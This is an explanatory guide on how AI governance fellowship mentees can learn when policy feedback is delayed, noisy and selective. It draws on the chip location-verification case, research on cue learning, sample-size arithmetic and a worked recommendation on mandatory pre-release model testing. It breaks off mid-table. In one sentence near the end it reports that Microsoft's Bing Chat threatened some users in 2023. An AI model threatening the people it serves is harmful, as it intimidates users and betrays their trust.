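# Learning AI governance research when feedback is slow and ambiguous

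## What AI governance trainees produce and why clear verdicts are rare

AI governance researchers study how governments, companies and international bodies should steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. They work on practical questions, such as what tests a company should run before it releases a model, who should investigate when an AI system causes harm, and how to keep advanced chips away from smugglers. Many newcomers learn the work in a fellowship, where a mentee spends a few months on a project under an experienced researcher, the mentor.

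People usually get better at a task by seeing how their attempts turn out. In AI governance this is slow and sometimes impossible. *AI policy and strategy research*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, says several experts warn that much of the field's research may prove useless. It adds that results take a long time to appear. Even after a government enacts a policy, it is usually hard to know whether a particular piece of research made a difference, or whether the policy was good overall.

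Outcome feedback is information about what happened after a forecast or recommendation. Process feedback is comment on how someone reached a judgement, whatever happened afterwards. When outcomes are late or missing, mentors and mentees also use substitute signals, meaning anything that lets them judge the work without knowing its results, such as a reviewer's objections, an official's reply, or a score on a practice question.

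### What a mentee writes

The simplest product is a forecast, which gives the probability that an event will happen by a certain date, such as a 70% chance that Congress will pass a chip-tracking law before the end of the year. Its verdict comes at resolution, when the question gets a definite answer under rules the forecasters set beforehand.

A memo with a recommendation is harder to mark. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the advocacy group AI Policy Network, offers a sample task to fellows at MATS, a research fellowship in AI safety and governance. In it, the President, alarmed about superintelligence, has called the heads of the AI companies and his security advisers to an emergency meeting. The fellow picks two or three questions the President might ask (how far ahead is China? what could we verify in 30 days?), gives best-guess answers with explicit confidence levels, tests them for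 weak points, and delivers a decision memo with a one-page options paper. Some of the answers are forecasts that events could check, but the advice on what the President should do is harder to check this way.

Longer reports contain still more claims. Wildeford also suggests studying the legal powers of air-crash investigators and working out what a law on AI incidents could look like. Mauricio Baker, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, suggests writing a proposal for tracking AI's effects on jobs, with a draft survey and a budget. A reader can check the account of existing law or the budget within days, but it would take years to find out whether the new law or survey did any good.

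The programmes are short. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) runs its winter fellowship in London from 18 January to 9 April 2027, according to *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*. Each fellow has one supervisor and spends the first two weeks exploring the field before settling on a proposal. The fellow may then produce a report, white paper, journal article, op-ed or blog post. MATS runs for twelve weeks over almost the same dates. According to MATS's *Policy and Governance*, its autumn 2026 round lasted ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December, and participants aimed to produce finished documents, such as policy memos and comments on draft regulations, for readers including regulators, standards bodies and AI companies' governance teams.

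Contact with mentors is limited too. Wildeford offers one to two hours of individual meetings a week. Baker offers about one hour, shared by the whole team on team projects, plus written comments on plans and drafts. In another MATS stream, the fellow meets each of two mentors for half an hour a week and submits work for comment every week. Over twelve weeks, one to two hours a week adds up to 12 to 24 hours. MATS's *Winter 2026* describes a funded extension of six to twelve months for fellows who show strong promise, so a fellow gets at most about fifteen months of supervision.

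### One recommendation, from report to bill

Policies take longer to play out, as one proposal about AI chips illustrates. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research nonprofit, published *Location Verification for AI Chips* in 2024. A mentee might hope to write this sort of report. IAPS's *2025 AI Policy Fellows* lists a fellow who worked on the same subject, mapping ways to verify compliance with American export controls on chips.

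The United States restricts exports of its best AI chips to China, and smugglers move them there through other countries. Under the proposal, a chip exchanges a short encrypted message with a server at a known location, and the travel time limits how far away the chip can be. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200,000 kilometres a second. A chip in Tokyo reaches a server in Osaka in 4.665 milliseconds, so it must be within 933 kilometres of Osaka, which makes a location in China implausible. A chip in Shanghai takes 24.24 milliseconds, so it could be up to 4,848 kilometres away. The check cannot rule out China in that case, which gives an investigator reason to look further.

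The report claimed that software alone would probably be enough on existing chips, that a few dozen servers at most would cover the world, and that the system would likely cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. It also claimed that the system could deter some smugglers. The report therefore recommended that chip designers consider trying the system on the chips most at risk, without waiting for a law.

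If the designers had ignored this and nothing else had happened, the writers would have learned very little. A company that doesn't act on a proposal may have found a flaw in it, never read it, or had commercial reasons. Transformer's 2025 article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* attributed the reluctance of Nvidia, the leading designer, to fear of losing foreign customers' trust.

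Congress took up the idea. In May 2025, Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* reported that eight House members from both parties had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require technology to verify a chip's location before export. Two months later, the White House's AI Action Plan called for the government to explore the same thing. This sequence is consistent with influence, but also with lawmakers reacting to news stories about smuggling, which is the motive Reuters gave.

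In March 2026, a House committee passed a changed version of the bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares it with the original, quoting the text at length but disclaiming any legal training. The deadline for basic security mechanisms moved from 180 days after enactment to one year. A location check by timed messages became one of about four options, including periodic on-site audits, from which the Commerce Department would choose. For stronger mechanisms, "shall" became "may", and in the worst case they might not be compulsory until about four years after the Act passes. If this version fails to stop smuggling, the failure will provide little evidence about the 2024 proposal, because the department may have picked the audits.

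The reasons for adoption are just as hard to determine. In July 2026 *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Chip Security Act would go into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill. Revelations followed in the autumn about an affair between Nvidia's Jensen Huang and a former executive of another company, whom US officials have accused of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the allegation, and Huang denies sharing sensitive information. The headline of Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) attributes Congress's interest in such legislation to the scandal. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, also write that the chip measures gained momentum after the scandal, and report that the House text of 8 December contained chip-tracking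 requirements. The scandal cannot be the whole explanation, since the Act was already expected to go into the Senate bill in July, but nobody can say how much of the rest is due to a technical report from 2024.

If the bill becomes law that winter, the deadline for basic mechanisms will be around the end of 2027, at least three years after the report came out. Smuggling may then fall for other reasons. The same bill would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and give Congress power over advanced chip exports. Transformer described pressures in the opposite direction. Looser export controls would reduce demand for smuggled chips, and China's reported effort to triple its own production might do the same. Recorded smuggling is also an awkward measure, because it could rise if the system works and catches more smugglers.

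Some of the report's claims could be checked sooner, without waiting for a law. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster recalled Nvidia's staff telling him, of the tracking measures, "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster is a cosponsor recalling private talks, with nothing in writing, but his account bears directly on feasibility. On cost, Transformer cites a later IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. That is well above the original figure, although a demonstration on Nvidia chips used Google's cloud servers, which suggests a cheaper route.

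### Five faults in the feedback

The chip case mixes together five faults that are worth keeping apart, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

The most obvious problem is delay, because the result arrives after the mentee has left and perhaps forgotten the reasoning. Noise is chance variation. Even when a forecaster is exactly right to give events an 80% chance, about one in five won't happen, so a single miss proves little. Multiple causes are a different problem. Even if the other causes are large, steady and push in a known direction, as an export ban would, it may still be unclear how much the tracking rule contributed.

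When an outcome has several possible causes, researchers often compare places that adopted a policy with similar places that did not. A single national law may have no such comparison, which leaves researchers without the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had the policy or the advice been different. The last fault is selection, because results exist only for advice that somebody adopted. A mentee who writes five memos and sees an agency take up one can learn, at best, how that one turned out. Agencies also do not choose advice at random, and may prefer advice that is cheap or that agrees with what they already planned.

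### Kind and wicked learning environments

Psychologists call a learning environment kind when feedback is plentiful and accurate, so that experience teaches the right lessons, and wicked when feedback is poor, misleading or missing. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) makes the distinction more exact by comparing the setting where a person learns with the "target" setting, where the person applies the lesson. The environment is kind when the information in the two settings matches, apart from random error. The paper sorts the possibilities into six cases and illustrates each with a personnel manager who learns from past applicants how well a test predicts performance, then uses the test on new ones.

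| Case | Learning setting and target setting | The personnel manager |
|---|---|---|
| A (kind) | They match exactly | Test scores predict performance perfectly |
| B (kind) | They match apart from random error | Test scores predict performance imperfectly |
| C (wicked) | The learner's data lack part of the target | Low scorers never got the job, so their performance is unknown |
| D (wicked) | The target is only part of what the learner saw | Top scorers have stopped applying, and the manager has not noticed |
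| E (wicked) | They overlap only in part, for systematic reasons | Those who got the job also got special treatment, which raised their performance |
| F (wicked) | They have nothing in common | The manager goes by looks, which have no bearing on performance |

Hogarth and colleagues do not discuss policy research, and the five faults fit their cases unevenly. Noise is Case B, so a merely noisy environment still counts as kind. The errors have no direction, and over enough cases they average out. That is small comfort to someone with three finished projects, and Hogarth and colleagues concede that heavy noise can make prediction worse in Case B than in some wicked cases. (How much people do learn from noisy results is a question for laboratory studies.)

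Selection matches Case C almost exactly, with rejected memos in place of rejected applicants. The missing counterfactual also fits best there, because it is data the learner lacks, but it is harder to fix. A firm could hire a few low scorers to see how they do, whereas a country cannot both pass a law and not pass it.

Several causes may fall under B or E. The other causes behave much like noise if they are unrelated to the advice, but they bias the lesson if they accompany its adoption. For example, an agency that likes a recommendation may also give it money and its best staff, just as the firm gives its new hires good mentors. The writer may then credit the recommendation with what the staff achieved.

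In the extreme form of Case E, a judgement causes its own confirmation. Hogarth and colleagues retell a story from the medical writer Lewis Thomas about a New York physician of the early twentieth century who was famous for spotting typhoid early. He believed he could detect the disease by feeling the tongue, so he felt one patient's tongue after another and predicted typhoid. He was always right, because his hands were spreading the infection. The results he saw were accurate and came quickly, and each one made him more confident in a worthless method. A policy forecaster can do something similar on a smaller scale. If a respected analyst says that a bill will fail and its supporters stop working for it, the bill fails and the analyst appears to have good judgement.

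Delay has no case of its own because the scheme compares the content of two settings, not the time between them. Delay does harm indirectly, by keeping the number of completed examples small and by leaving time for the world to change before anyone applies the lesson. Such a change can turn a kind environment into Case D or E.

### When experience deserves trust

Mentors have more experience than mentees, so it matters whether that experience makes their judgement reliable. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing where intuition fails, while Klein had studied experts, such as fire commanders, whose intuition works. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuitive judgement. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, which are stable signs of what is going on or what will follow. The person must also have had an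 adequate opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. A person's confidence in an intuition is not a guide to whether it is sound, because a false intuition feels the same as a skilled one.

Kahneman and Klein argue that long-term political forecasting fails the first condition. They describe it as close to a zero-validity environment, based largely on Philip Tetlock's long study of expert forecasts, in which experienced specialists predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. The inference is a little hasty, because experts would also do badly if usable regularities existed but nobody had received clear enough feedback to learn them, and Kahneman and Klein themselves call the feedback on long-term judgements "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". The distinction matters somewhat in practice for a mentee, since better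 feedback could help only if there are regularities to learn. Either way, a mentor's gut feeling about what a law will do in ten years deserves little deference.

In AI governance, a lesson may also be out of date by the time a trainee learns it. Wildeford prefers to set projects only when the programme starts, because policy needs change so rapidly. In 2025 Transformer quoted an analyst who warned that location checks make sense only while the US government cares about restricting China's access to chips, and that this "may not exist for much longer." White House policy was then shifting towards protecting American chip firms' market share. A mentee could reasonably have concluded that export controls were becoming less important, but by December 2026 there was a House bill to tighten them. The opposite lesson, that Congress is eager to act on chips, could become outdated just as quickly.

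Hogarth and colleagues class changing environments as a likely Case E, but they make an exception when the learner can infer the pattern of change from experience, as with the seasons. Parts of politics also follow a regular pattern. The US Congress takes up a defence bill every year and nearly always passes it, so knowing how a proposal gets into the bill should stay useful after any particular dispute over chips ends.

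Some forecasts about AI also resolve within months. A MATS fellow who started on 28 September 2026 could have estimated the probability that the House text of the defence bill would include chip tracking by the end of the year. The answer came on 8 December, four days after the programme ended. Scored forecasting requires many questions like this. Good scores on them would show that the fellow can predict what Congress will do, but would not show whether chip tracking stops smugglers. Kahneman and Klein saw a risk that finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts, who get ample feedback on short-term judgements, will carry the resulting confidence over to long-term ones, where they lack comparable skill.

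## How much a learner can infer from results

Suppose an agency adopts a mentee's recommendation and the problem then gets better. That single result is only weak evidence that the advice was sound. To illustrate with invented numbers, say that a good result follows sound advice 60% of the time and unsound advice 45% of the time. The two figures are close because budgets, elections and companies' behaviour also affect the result.

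A mentee who starts undecided, giving the advice a 50% chance of being sound, can use Bayes' rule to work out the new probability after a good result:

(0.5 × 0.60) ÷ (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.45) ≈ 0.57

The success moved the probability from 50% to 57%, and a failure would have moved it to 42%. If the mentee gave similar advice three times and all three results were good, the probability would reach 70%, but even sound advice produces three successes in three attempts only 22% of the time. Mixed results are more likely, and they largely cancel out. After 50 results in the proportions expected from sound advice, 30 good and 20 bad, the probability would be about 91%.

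### How many verdicts it takes

Statisticians who plan a trial start from the other end. They decide how small a difference they want to detect, then calculate how many results they need. Suppose that ordinary advice in some area succeeds at a known rate p₀, and that a researcher's advice succeeds at a higher rate p₁. The number of independent verdicts it takes to tell the two apart is roughly:

n = [a√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + b√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₀)²

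The constant a sets the rate of false alarms. At 1.645, a researcher whose advice is ordinary has a 5% chance of passing as better (a one-sided 5% test). The constant b sets the rate of misses, and at 0.842 a researcher who is better has an 80% chance of passing (80% power). With rates of 60% and 50%, the numerator is about 1.525 and the denominator is 0.01, so n is 153. With rates of 70% and 50%, n is only 37, because halving the gap between the rates roughly quadruples n.

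The table applies the formula to a few cases, again with invented success rates. The last column assumes that agencies adopt one recommendation in ten.

| Success rates to tell apart | Verdicts | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 70% from 50% | 37 | 370 |
| 60% from 45% | 68 | 680 |
| 60% from 50% | 153 | 1,530 |
| 60% from 45%, with one verdict in five wrong | 190 | 1,900 |

The bottom row allows for ambiguity. If whoever judges the results misjudges one in five successes and one in five failures, the rates of 60% and 45% look like 56% and 47%. That nearly triples the number of verdicts needed to tell them apart.

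Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the success rate of ordinary advice is known, and it usually isn't. Someone who had to estimate it from a colleague's record would need about 305 verdicts on each person to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 50% one. The formula also assumes that verdicts are independent, but one change of government can cause several recommendations to fail at once.

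If one recommendation in ten is adopted, a mentee who makes five has a 59% chance of seeing none adopted. A researcher who made ten a year would get about one verdict a year, and would need 37 years for the easiest comparison in the table. If a fellowship pooled the records of 30 fellows who each made five recommendations per round, it would get about 15 verdicts per round, or 150 over ten rounds. That might be enough to show whether the programme's advice was better than average, but it would show little about any one fellow.

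The adopted tenth may also be unrepresentative. Suppose half of a researcher's recommendations are easy and would succeed 80% of the time if agencies tried them, while the other half are hard and would succeed 40% of the time. The true overall success rate is 60%. If agencies adopt 15% of the easy recommendations and 5% of the hard ones, three-quarters of the verdicts will concern easy recommendations. The visible success rate will then be 70%, and more verdicts would make the researcher more confident in that figure without correcting it.

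People do not reliably correct for this kind of gap. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe shop managers who must estimate demand from past sales. A manager with unsold stock knows the exact demand, while one who sells out knows only that demand was higher than the stock. People in this position come to underestimate demand, even when they are trained in the basics of supply management and have incentives to be accurate.

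### Learning from several imperfect cues

The arithmetic so far assumes a learner who gives each result exactly the right weight. Psychologists have measured how far real people fall short of that, mostly with a task called multiple-cue probability learning. A participant sees a few cues, such as three numbers, uses them to predict another number, and then sees the correct answer, often repeating this hundreds of times. The cues only partly determine the answer, because the experimenter adds random error to it. The task is a little like predicting whether a bill will pass from its number of cosponsors, the committee chair's views and the time left in the session, except that the answer arrives within seconds.

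Klayman (1983), in *Learning in a Probabilistic Environment*, summed up thirty years of this work by writing that people seemed "absolutely terrible" at it. His main example was an experiment by Hoffman, Earle and Slovic, in which the correct answer came from this rule:

Y = 0.8 sin x₁ + 0.4 sin x₂ + 0.2 sin x₃ + random error

The first cue mattered most and the third least. Random error made up 12% of the variation in the answers, so someone who knew the rule could have made predictions that correlated .94 with them, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. After 200 rounds with the correct answer given each time, the average participant had reached .21, which explains about 4% of the variation out of a possible 88%.

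In a 1980 review that Klayman quotes, the psychologist Berndt Brehmer concluded that people "do not learn optimal strategies from experience", even with massive amounts of practice, because they lack adequate mental tools for dealing with chance. They drop correct ideas after a few misses and later return to ideas they had already rejected.

*Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (Holzworth, 1999) summarises research going back to 1951 on tasks in which people learn to predict an outcome from imperfect cues. In one study, Kuylenstierna and Brehmer gave 32 high-school students memory aids and explained the statistical nature of the task. The students did somewhat better, but they still failed to see that a straight line was the best rule and tried more complicated rules that would also account for the random variation.

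Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, whose study is also in Holzworth's bibliography, gave students a simple decision rule that would be right about 70% of the time. Students they warned against abandoning the rule did well. Students offered cash rewards for accuracy did worse than those offered none, and they changed strategy more often after a mistake. In a second experiment, people who had expertise, or thought they had, used the rule less and got worse results than people with less expertise. A policy researcher whose sensible forecast has just failed in public faces at least as much temptation as those students to change a method that was working.

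### Rules that people do learn

The .21 in Hoffman, Earle and Slovic's experiment is a poor guide to learning in general because their rule was unusual. It followed a sine curve, so a higher cue value sometimes meant a higher answer and sometimes a lower one. People do much better with linear rules, where raising a cue always moves the outcome in the same direction. Klayman cites a 1978 study by Brehmer and Kuylenstierna in which the best attainable correlation was .80 and participants passed .70 after 60 rounds. Chance accounted for 36% of the variation in that task, three times as much as in the sine task, so the shape of the rule must explain much of the failure that Klayman attributed to noise.

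Peterson, Hammond and Summers got a similar result in 1965. According to Holzworth, their 57 participants used three cues with a linear rule and reached about .73 out of a possible .83 over 200 rounds. They weighted the cues .41, .33 and .21, close to the best values of .50, .33 and .17.

In a companion study, 29 nurses learned a rule that changed halfway through, when the most useful cue and the useless one switched roles. The nurses had ranked the cues correctly within the first 20 rounds, but after the switch they needed until the third block of 20 to get the new order right, even though they got an immediate answer every round. Someone who gets one verdict a year has little hope of noticing from those verdicts that, say, the politics of export controls have changed.

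Klayman suspected that the standard task left out the most important part of learning. Experimenters give participants the cues and ask them to work out the weights, but in ordinary life people must first discover which cues matter. Omitting an important cue usually harms predictions more than weighting it badly, because even crude weights on the right cues predict fairly well.

To test this, Klayman had 12 college students predict where a moving point would stop on a computer screen scattered with shapes. Six things affected the answer. Only two were obvious from the display, the size and shape of the figure near the point's path. The students had to discover the other four, such as how close the path came to the figure and whether the point was moving left or right. The figure's pattern of stripes or checks was eye-catching but irrelevant. In each half-hour learning session, the students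 experimented with screens they designed themselves. They then took a test on 16 new screens. They did this twice a day for seven days, about ten hours in all.

The students' scores rose gradually, at least until the sixth day, and most students were still improving at the end. Six of them also wrote daily hints for an imaginary beginner. The hints suggest that the students improved mainly by finding new cues that worked and replacing weak cues with better ones. They rarely mentioned how much weight a cue deserved.

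The experiment was small, and its conditions made discovery easier, because students could run as many tests as they had time for and the task had no random element. *Cue Discovery in Probabilistic Environments* (Klayman, 1988) followed it up with two studies of 36 students in total. They too discovered cues from outcome feedback, and did better when they could design their own experiments. Random error may have made discovery harder but did not prevent it. So Brehmer's conclusion is too broad as a claim about all learning from experience, though it holds up well for irregular rules that people must work out from results alone.

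### Telling learners how the cues work

If people learn slowly from results, it might be quicker to tell them how each cue relates to the outcome than to let them work it out. Researchers call this task information. For example, a mentor might tell a mentee that the committee chair's support matters more than the number of cosponsors. Information about the learner's own habits, such as "you rely too much on press coverage", is closer to process feedback.

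Todd and Hammond compared the approaches in a 1965 study, described by Holzworth, in which 72 students estimated a number from three features of a drawing. Students who could compare their own use of each feature with its true usefulness did better than those who saw only the correct answer each time. Giving students both kinds of feedback brought no further gain. In Hoffman, Earle and Slovic's work on the sine rule, participants failed to learn the rule from outcomes, even when they could choose which examples to see. Participants did learn when a computer displayed the rule alongside their own responses.

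In *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992) asked 133 students to predict how many games baseball teams would win, then gave them different kinds of feedback a week later and had them repeat the task. Students who received task information improved more than students who received no feedback. Those who learned only how they had weighted the cues did no better than the group without feedback, and adding this to task information didn't help either. Balzer, Hammer and colleagues (1994) repeated the experiment with 323 students in *Effects of cognitive feedback components, display format, and elaboration on performance*, and again found that feedback had to include task information to improve performance. Todd and Hammond's study showed, for one task, that task information helps more than outcome feedback. The 1992 study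 could not show this because its comparison group received no feedback.

The extra information often doesn't help, however. In the largest of these studies, *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning* (Castellan, 1972), 972 students used the shape of a figure and the direction of its bars to predict which of two arrows would appear. All saw the correct answer on each of 300 rounds. Some also got regular messages about how useful the cues were, how they were using them, both, or what percentage of their answers were correct. None of the messages systematically raised the proportion of correct predictions.

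*The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* (2009) offers an explanation for this conflict, based on three experiments. Feedback helped in tasks like Castellan's if people could infer from it which way a cue pointed. Castellan's messages gave each cue a weight between zero and one, from which a student could learn that shape was useful but apparently not whether a square meant the left arrow or the right. The messages also stayed on the screen for only five seconds. A mentor who says that "industry opposition matters" leaves the direction of the effect similarly unclear, because opposition might kill a bill or might persuade its supporters that it would be effective.

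Tape, Kripal and Wigton, in Holzworth's summary, taught 60 medical students to estimate the risk of cardiovascular death from five risk factors, using 173 simulated patients. Students who saw the correct probability for each patient improved markedly, while those who saw the correct weights for the risk factors next to their own did no better than students with no feedback. A correct probability is much more informative than an outcome because it isn't affected by luck, but nobody can look up the correct probability that a bill will pass.

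*The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, a meta-analysis of 607 effects from research on feedback in general, found that feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but over a third of the interventions made it worse. A mentor therefore can't assume that more feedback is always better.

### What carries over to policy work

The participants in these experiments were mostly students, with a few nurses and doctors, and none of the tasks involved AI governance. The tasks were also much easier to learn from than policy work, because they gave a clear answer immediately after each prediction. If people struggle to learn a complicated rule from 200 immediate answers, a mentee is very unlikely to learn one from three late and ambiguous results. We can apply that conclusion to AI governance with some confidence, but not the specific numbers. It would be a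 mistake to tell mentees that 60 resolved forecasts will bring them close to their best possible performance because 60 rounds did so in a laboratory.

In other respects the laboratory tasks were harder. Many experiments gave the cues arbitrary names such as A, B and C, so participants could learn the rule only from the numbers. Adelman (1981) found that task information worked better than outcome feedback when the content of the task gave no hints about the rule. When the content gave accurate hints, according to Holzworth's summary, outcome feedback worked just as well. Policy cues have plenty of meaning, so a mentee knows before seeing any results why a hostile committee chair is bad for a bill.

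That background knowledge can also mislead. In experiments by Camerer, which Holzworth also describes, the outcomes depended on participants' own judgements and not on the cues. Like the physician who spread typhoid, participants became overconfident. They built elaborate rules from the cues' names and chance patterns.

A more basic limitation of task information is that it may be wrong. In the laboratory, the experimenter could disclose the rule because they had written it, but a mentor may be passing on a hunch. Knowledge is safest to rely on when it draws on many more cases than one person could see. Larrick and Feiler give the example of medical students, who learn treatments from thousands of past studies before they begin treating patients. In AI governance, a learner can therefore rely more on what older fields have found about topics such as how legislation progresses or how inspections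 work than on claims about what advanced AI will do to society.

Klayman's work suggests that mentees can make better use of the few results they get by looking for cues they had never considered. One failed bill is weak evidence about whether a mentee's general approach is good, but it may reveal such a cue, such as a second committee with the power to block the bill. Finding a cue takes one well-documented case and some curiosity about why things went as they did, but judging whether it matters in general takes more cases.

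A single result is weak evidence only when sound and unsound advice tend to produce similar results. Some claims within a recommendation can be tested in ways that make true and false claims much easier to tell apart. One example is the claim that existing chips can run a location check without new hardware. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a workable design would pass a demonstration 95% of the time and an unworkable one 10% of the time. A single pass would raise an undecided reader's confidence in the claim from 50% to about 90%, whereas a good result from the whole policy, years later, might raise the same reader's confidence in the recommendation from 50% to 57%.

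## Writing recommendations that can be checked later

A recommendation such as "the government should examine AI models before release" rests on several predictions. A mentee who writes down each prediction, with a date for checking it, can learn from the early ones without waiting for the rest.

### Five claims inside a recommendation

Most recommendations to a government assume that the problem will persist if nobody acts, that someone in power will adopt the policy, that an agency will carry it out, that the people or companies it regulates will comply, and that the harm will then fall. Any of these assumptions can be wrong even if the others are right. A law may pass but the agency may never get the staff to apply it, or every company may submit to a test that misses the danger.

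| Claim | When an answer comes |
|---|---|
| Without the policy, the problem persists | Within months or years if nobody adopts the policy; never if somebody does |
| Someone adopts the policy | Within months for early steps such as a committee vote, often years for a law |
| An agency carries it out | Usually a year or more after adoption |
| Those it regulates comply | Years, and only if somebody inspects |
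| The harm falls | Years for the trend; never for what the trend would have been without the policy |

To see why the split matters, suppose a policy has a 30% chance of being adopted. If it is adopted, there is a 70% chance that the agency carries it out. If the agency does, there is an 80% chance that companies comply, and if they comply, a 40% chance that the harm falls. (All the probabilities in this section are invented unless a source is named.) The chance of all four happening is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 7%. A mentee who asks only whether the policy worked will nearly always find that it didn't, usually because nobody adopted it.

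The Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting based a 2026 competition on a similar idea. Its organiser described policy as two predictions, one about what the future is likely to be and one about how an intervention would change it, and complained that policy reports rarely make either explicit. The Centre gave entrants forecasts on five AI scenarios, on subjects such as autonomous weapons and the effects of AI on the workforce, and a four-page template like the papers that political leaders receive. Entrants used both to set out a leader's options and recommend one. Judges with experience in fields including national security, energy and AI policy graded the 29 submissions.

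The Centre had supplied the forecasts, so entrants mainly practised the second prediction, which the last four claims in the table break into parts. Experienced readers graded the entries by their own judgement rather than by what later happened. Finding out which of the 29 entrants had predicted well would require a record of exactly what each expected to happen.

### Pre-release access in December 2026

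Suppose that in December 2026 a mentee has to advise whether the US government's voluntary arrangement for seeing AI models before release should become mandatory. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to design the arrangement. It would let developers give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing.

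It is less clear how voluntary the arrangement is in practice. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law and calls on Congress to act. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) quotes a White House official denying that the government approves companies' releases, but two other people told the reporters that the government was deciding who got early access. In June, Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that OpenAI, Google and others were submitting models while the White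 House was still urging Meta to join, so participation was not automatic.

The administration finalised the framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A month later Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that it remained unclear which models it covers. (Conner also wrote the think tank's article, so the two are not independent.)

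Six companies have made separate promises under a September accord with the White House. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they accepted in December. By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for technical safety controls. The promises are voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

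For a mandatory scheme, the administration would have to invoke an existing statute, which the order does not do, or get a new law from Congress, as the legal analysis site Just Security explains. The technical groundwork may be further along than the legal basis. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order's benchmark is what a workable mandatory system would need.

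Congress has made uneven progress. In mid-September, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described a debate about letting the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the election. In October, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

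Democrats then won control of Congress, starting in January 2027. They plan bills that would require independent testing of advanced AI, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). President Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules, and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats could also try to add AI rules to a bill that Congress must pass every year.

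After reading all this, the mentee recommends a law that gives government testers 30 days with each covered model before release. If companies already feel unable to refuse access, the law would mainly help by setting rules for the government. The mentee therefore adds that the testing agency must publish its criteria for which models are covered and report every year on how the access worked, and that it cannot block a release. The annual reports would also provide much of the evidence for checking the recommendation later.

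### Writing the record

The mentee now turns the advice into a list of predictions and fills in seven fields for each. The entry for one prediction, about Congress, could look like this.

1. The claim. "Congress will get serious about AI testing" is too vague to be wrong. A better version is "A House or Senate committee will approve a bill that requires government or independent testing of frontier models before release." Two people who disagree about AI policy should still be able to agree on whether this happened.
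2. The probability, here 55%. Readers can interpret "likely" in many ways, and only a number allows scoring.
3. The date by which it should happen, 30 June 2027, along with the date of writing.
4. The source that will settle it, which is the committee's published record of votes.
5. The main reasons. Democrats will control the committees, and AsiaOne names a representative, Lori Trahan, who plans such a bill.
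6. The strongest objection. New committees may spend the spring on hearings, and their leaders may see little point in approving a bill that the President would veto.
7. What would change the author's mind. A scheduled committee vote by the end of March would raise the figure to 75%. If nobody had introduced a suitable bill by then, it would drop to 25%.

The fourth field can be harder to fill in than it looks. A claim about what the voluntary framework says has no public source while the text is secret. Sometimes the only source is a company with a reason to keep quiet. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023 and that Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. A mentee who had predicted the cause would still not know whether the prediction was right. When no source is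 likely to appear, it is better to say so in the record than to pick a poor one.

The seventh field is useful before the deadline because it shows the mentee what news to look for. It also exposes beliefs that no news could change. If the mentee can't name any event that would change the 55%, the number probably isn't based on the reasons given in the fifth field.

It helps to have a colleague look for loopholes in the record before the mentee finalizes it. In this case, the colleague might ask whether a bill that covers only models sold to the government would count. The mentee then saves a dated copy and adds any change of mind as a new line, so that a later reviewer can see what the mentee believed at the time.

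### Ten claims about mandatory access

The table gives the mentee's ten claims in short form. "The law" means an act of Congress, passed by the end of 2029, that requires private developers to give the government access to frontier models before release.

| Claim | Probability | If it comes true, the advice looks |
|---|---|---|
| By 31 January 2027, all six companies in the accord have hired an external auditor, according to the companies or the White House | 70% | Weaker, because voluntary promises are holding |
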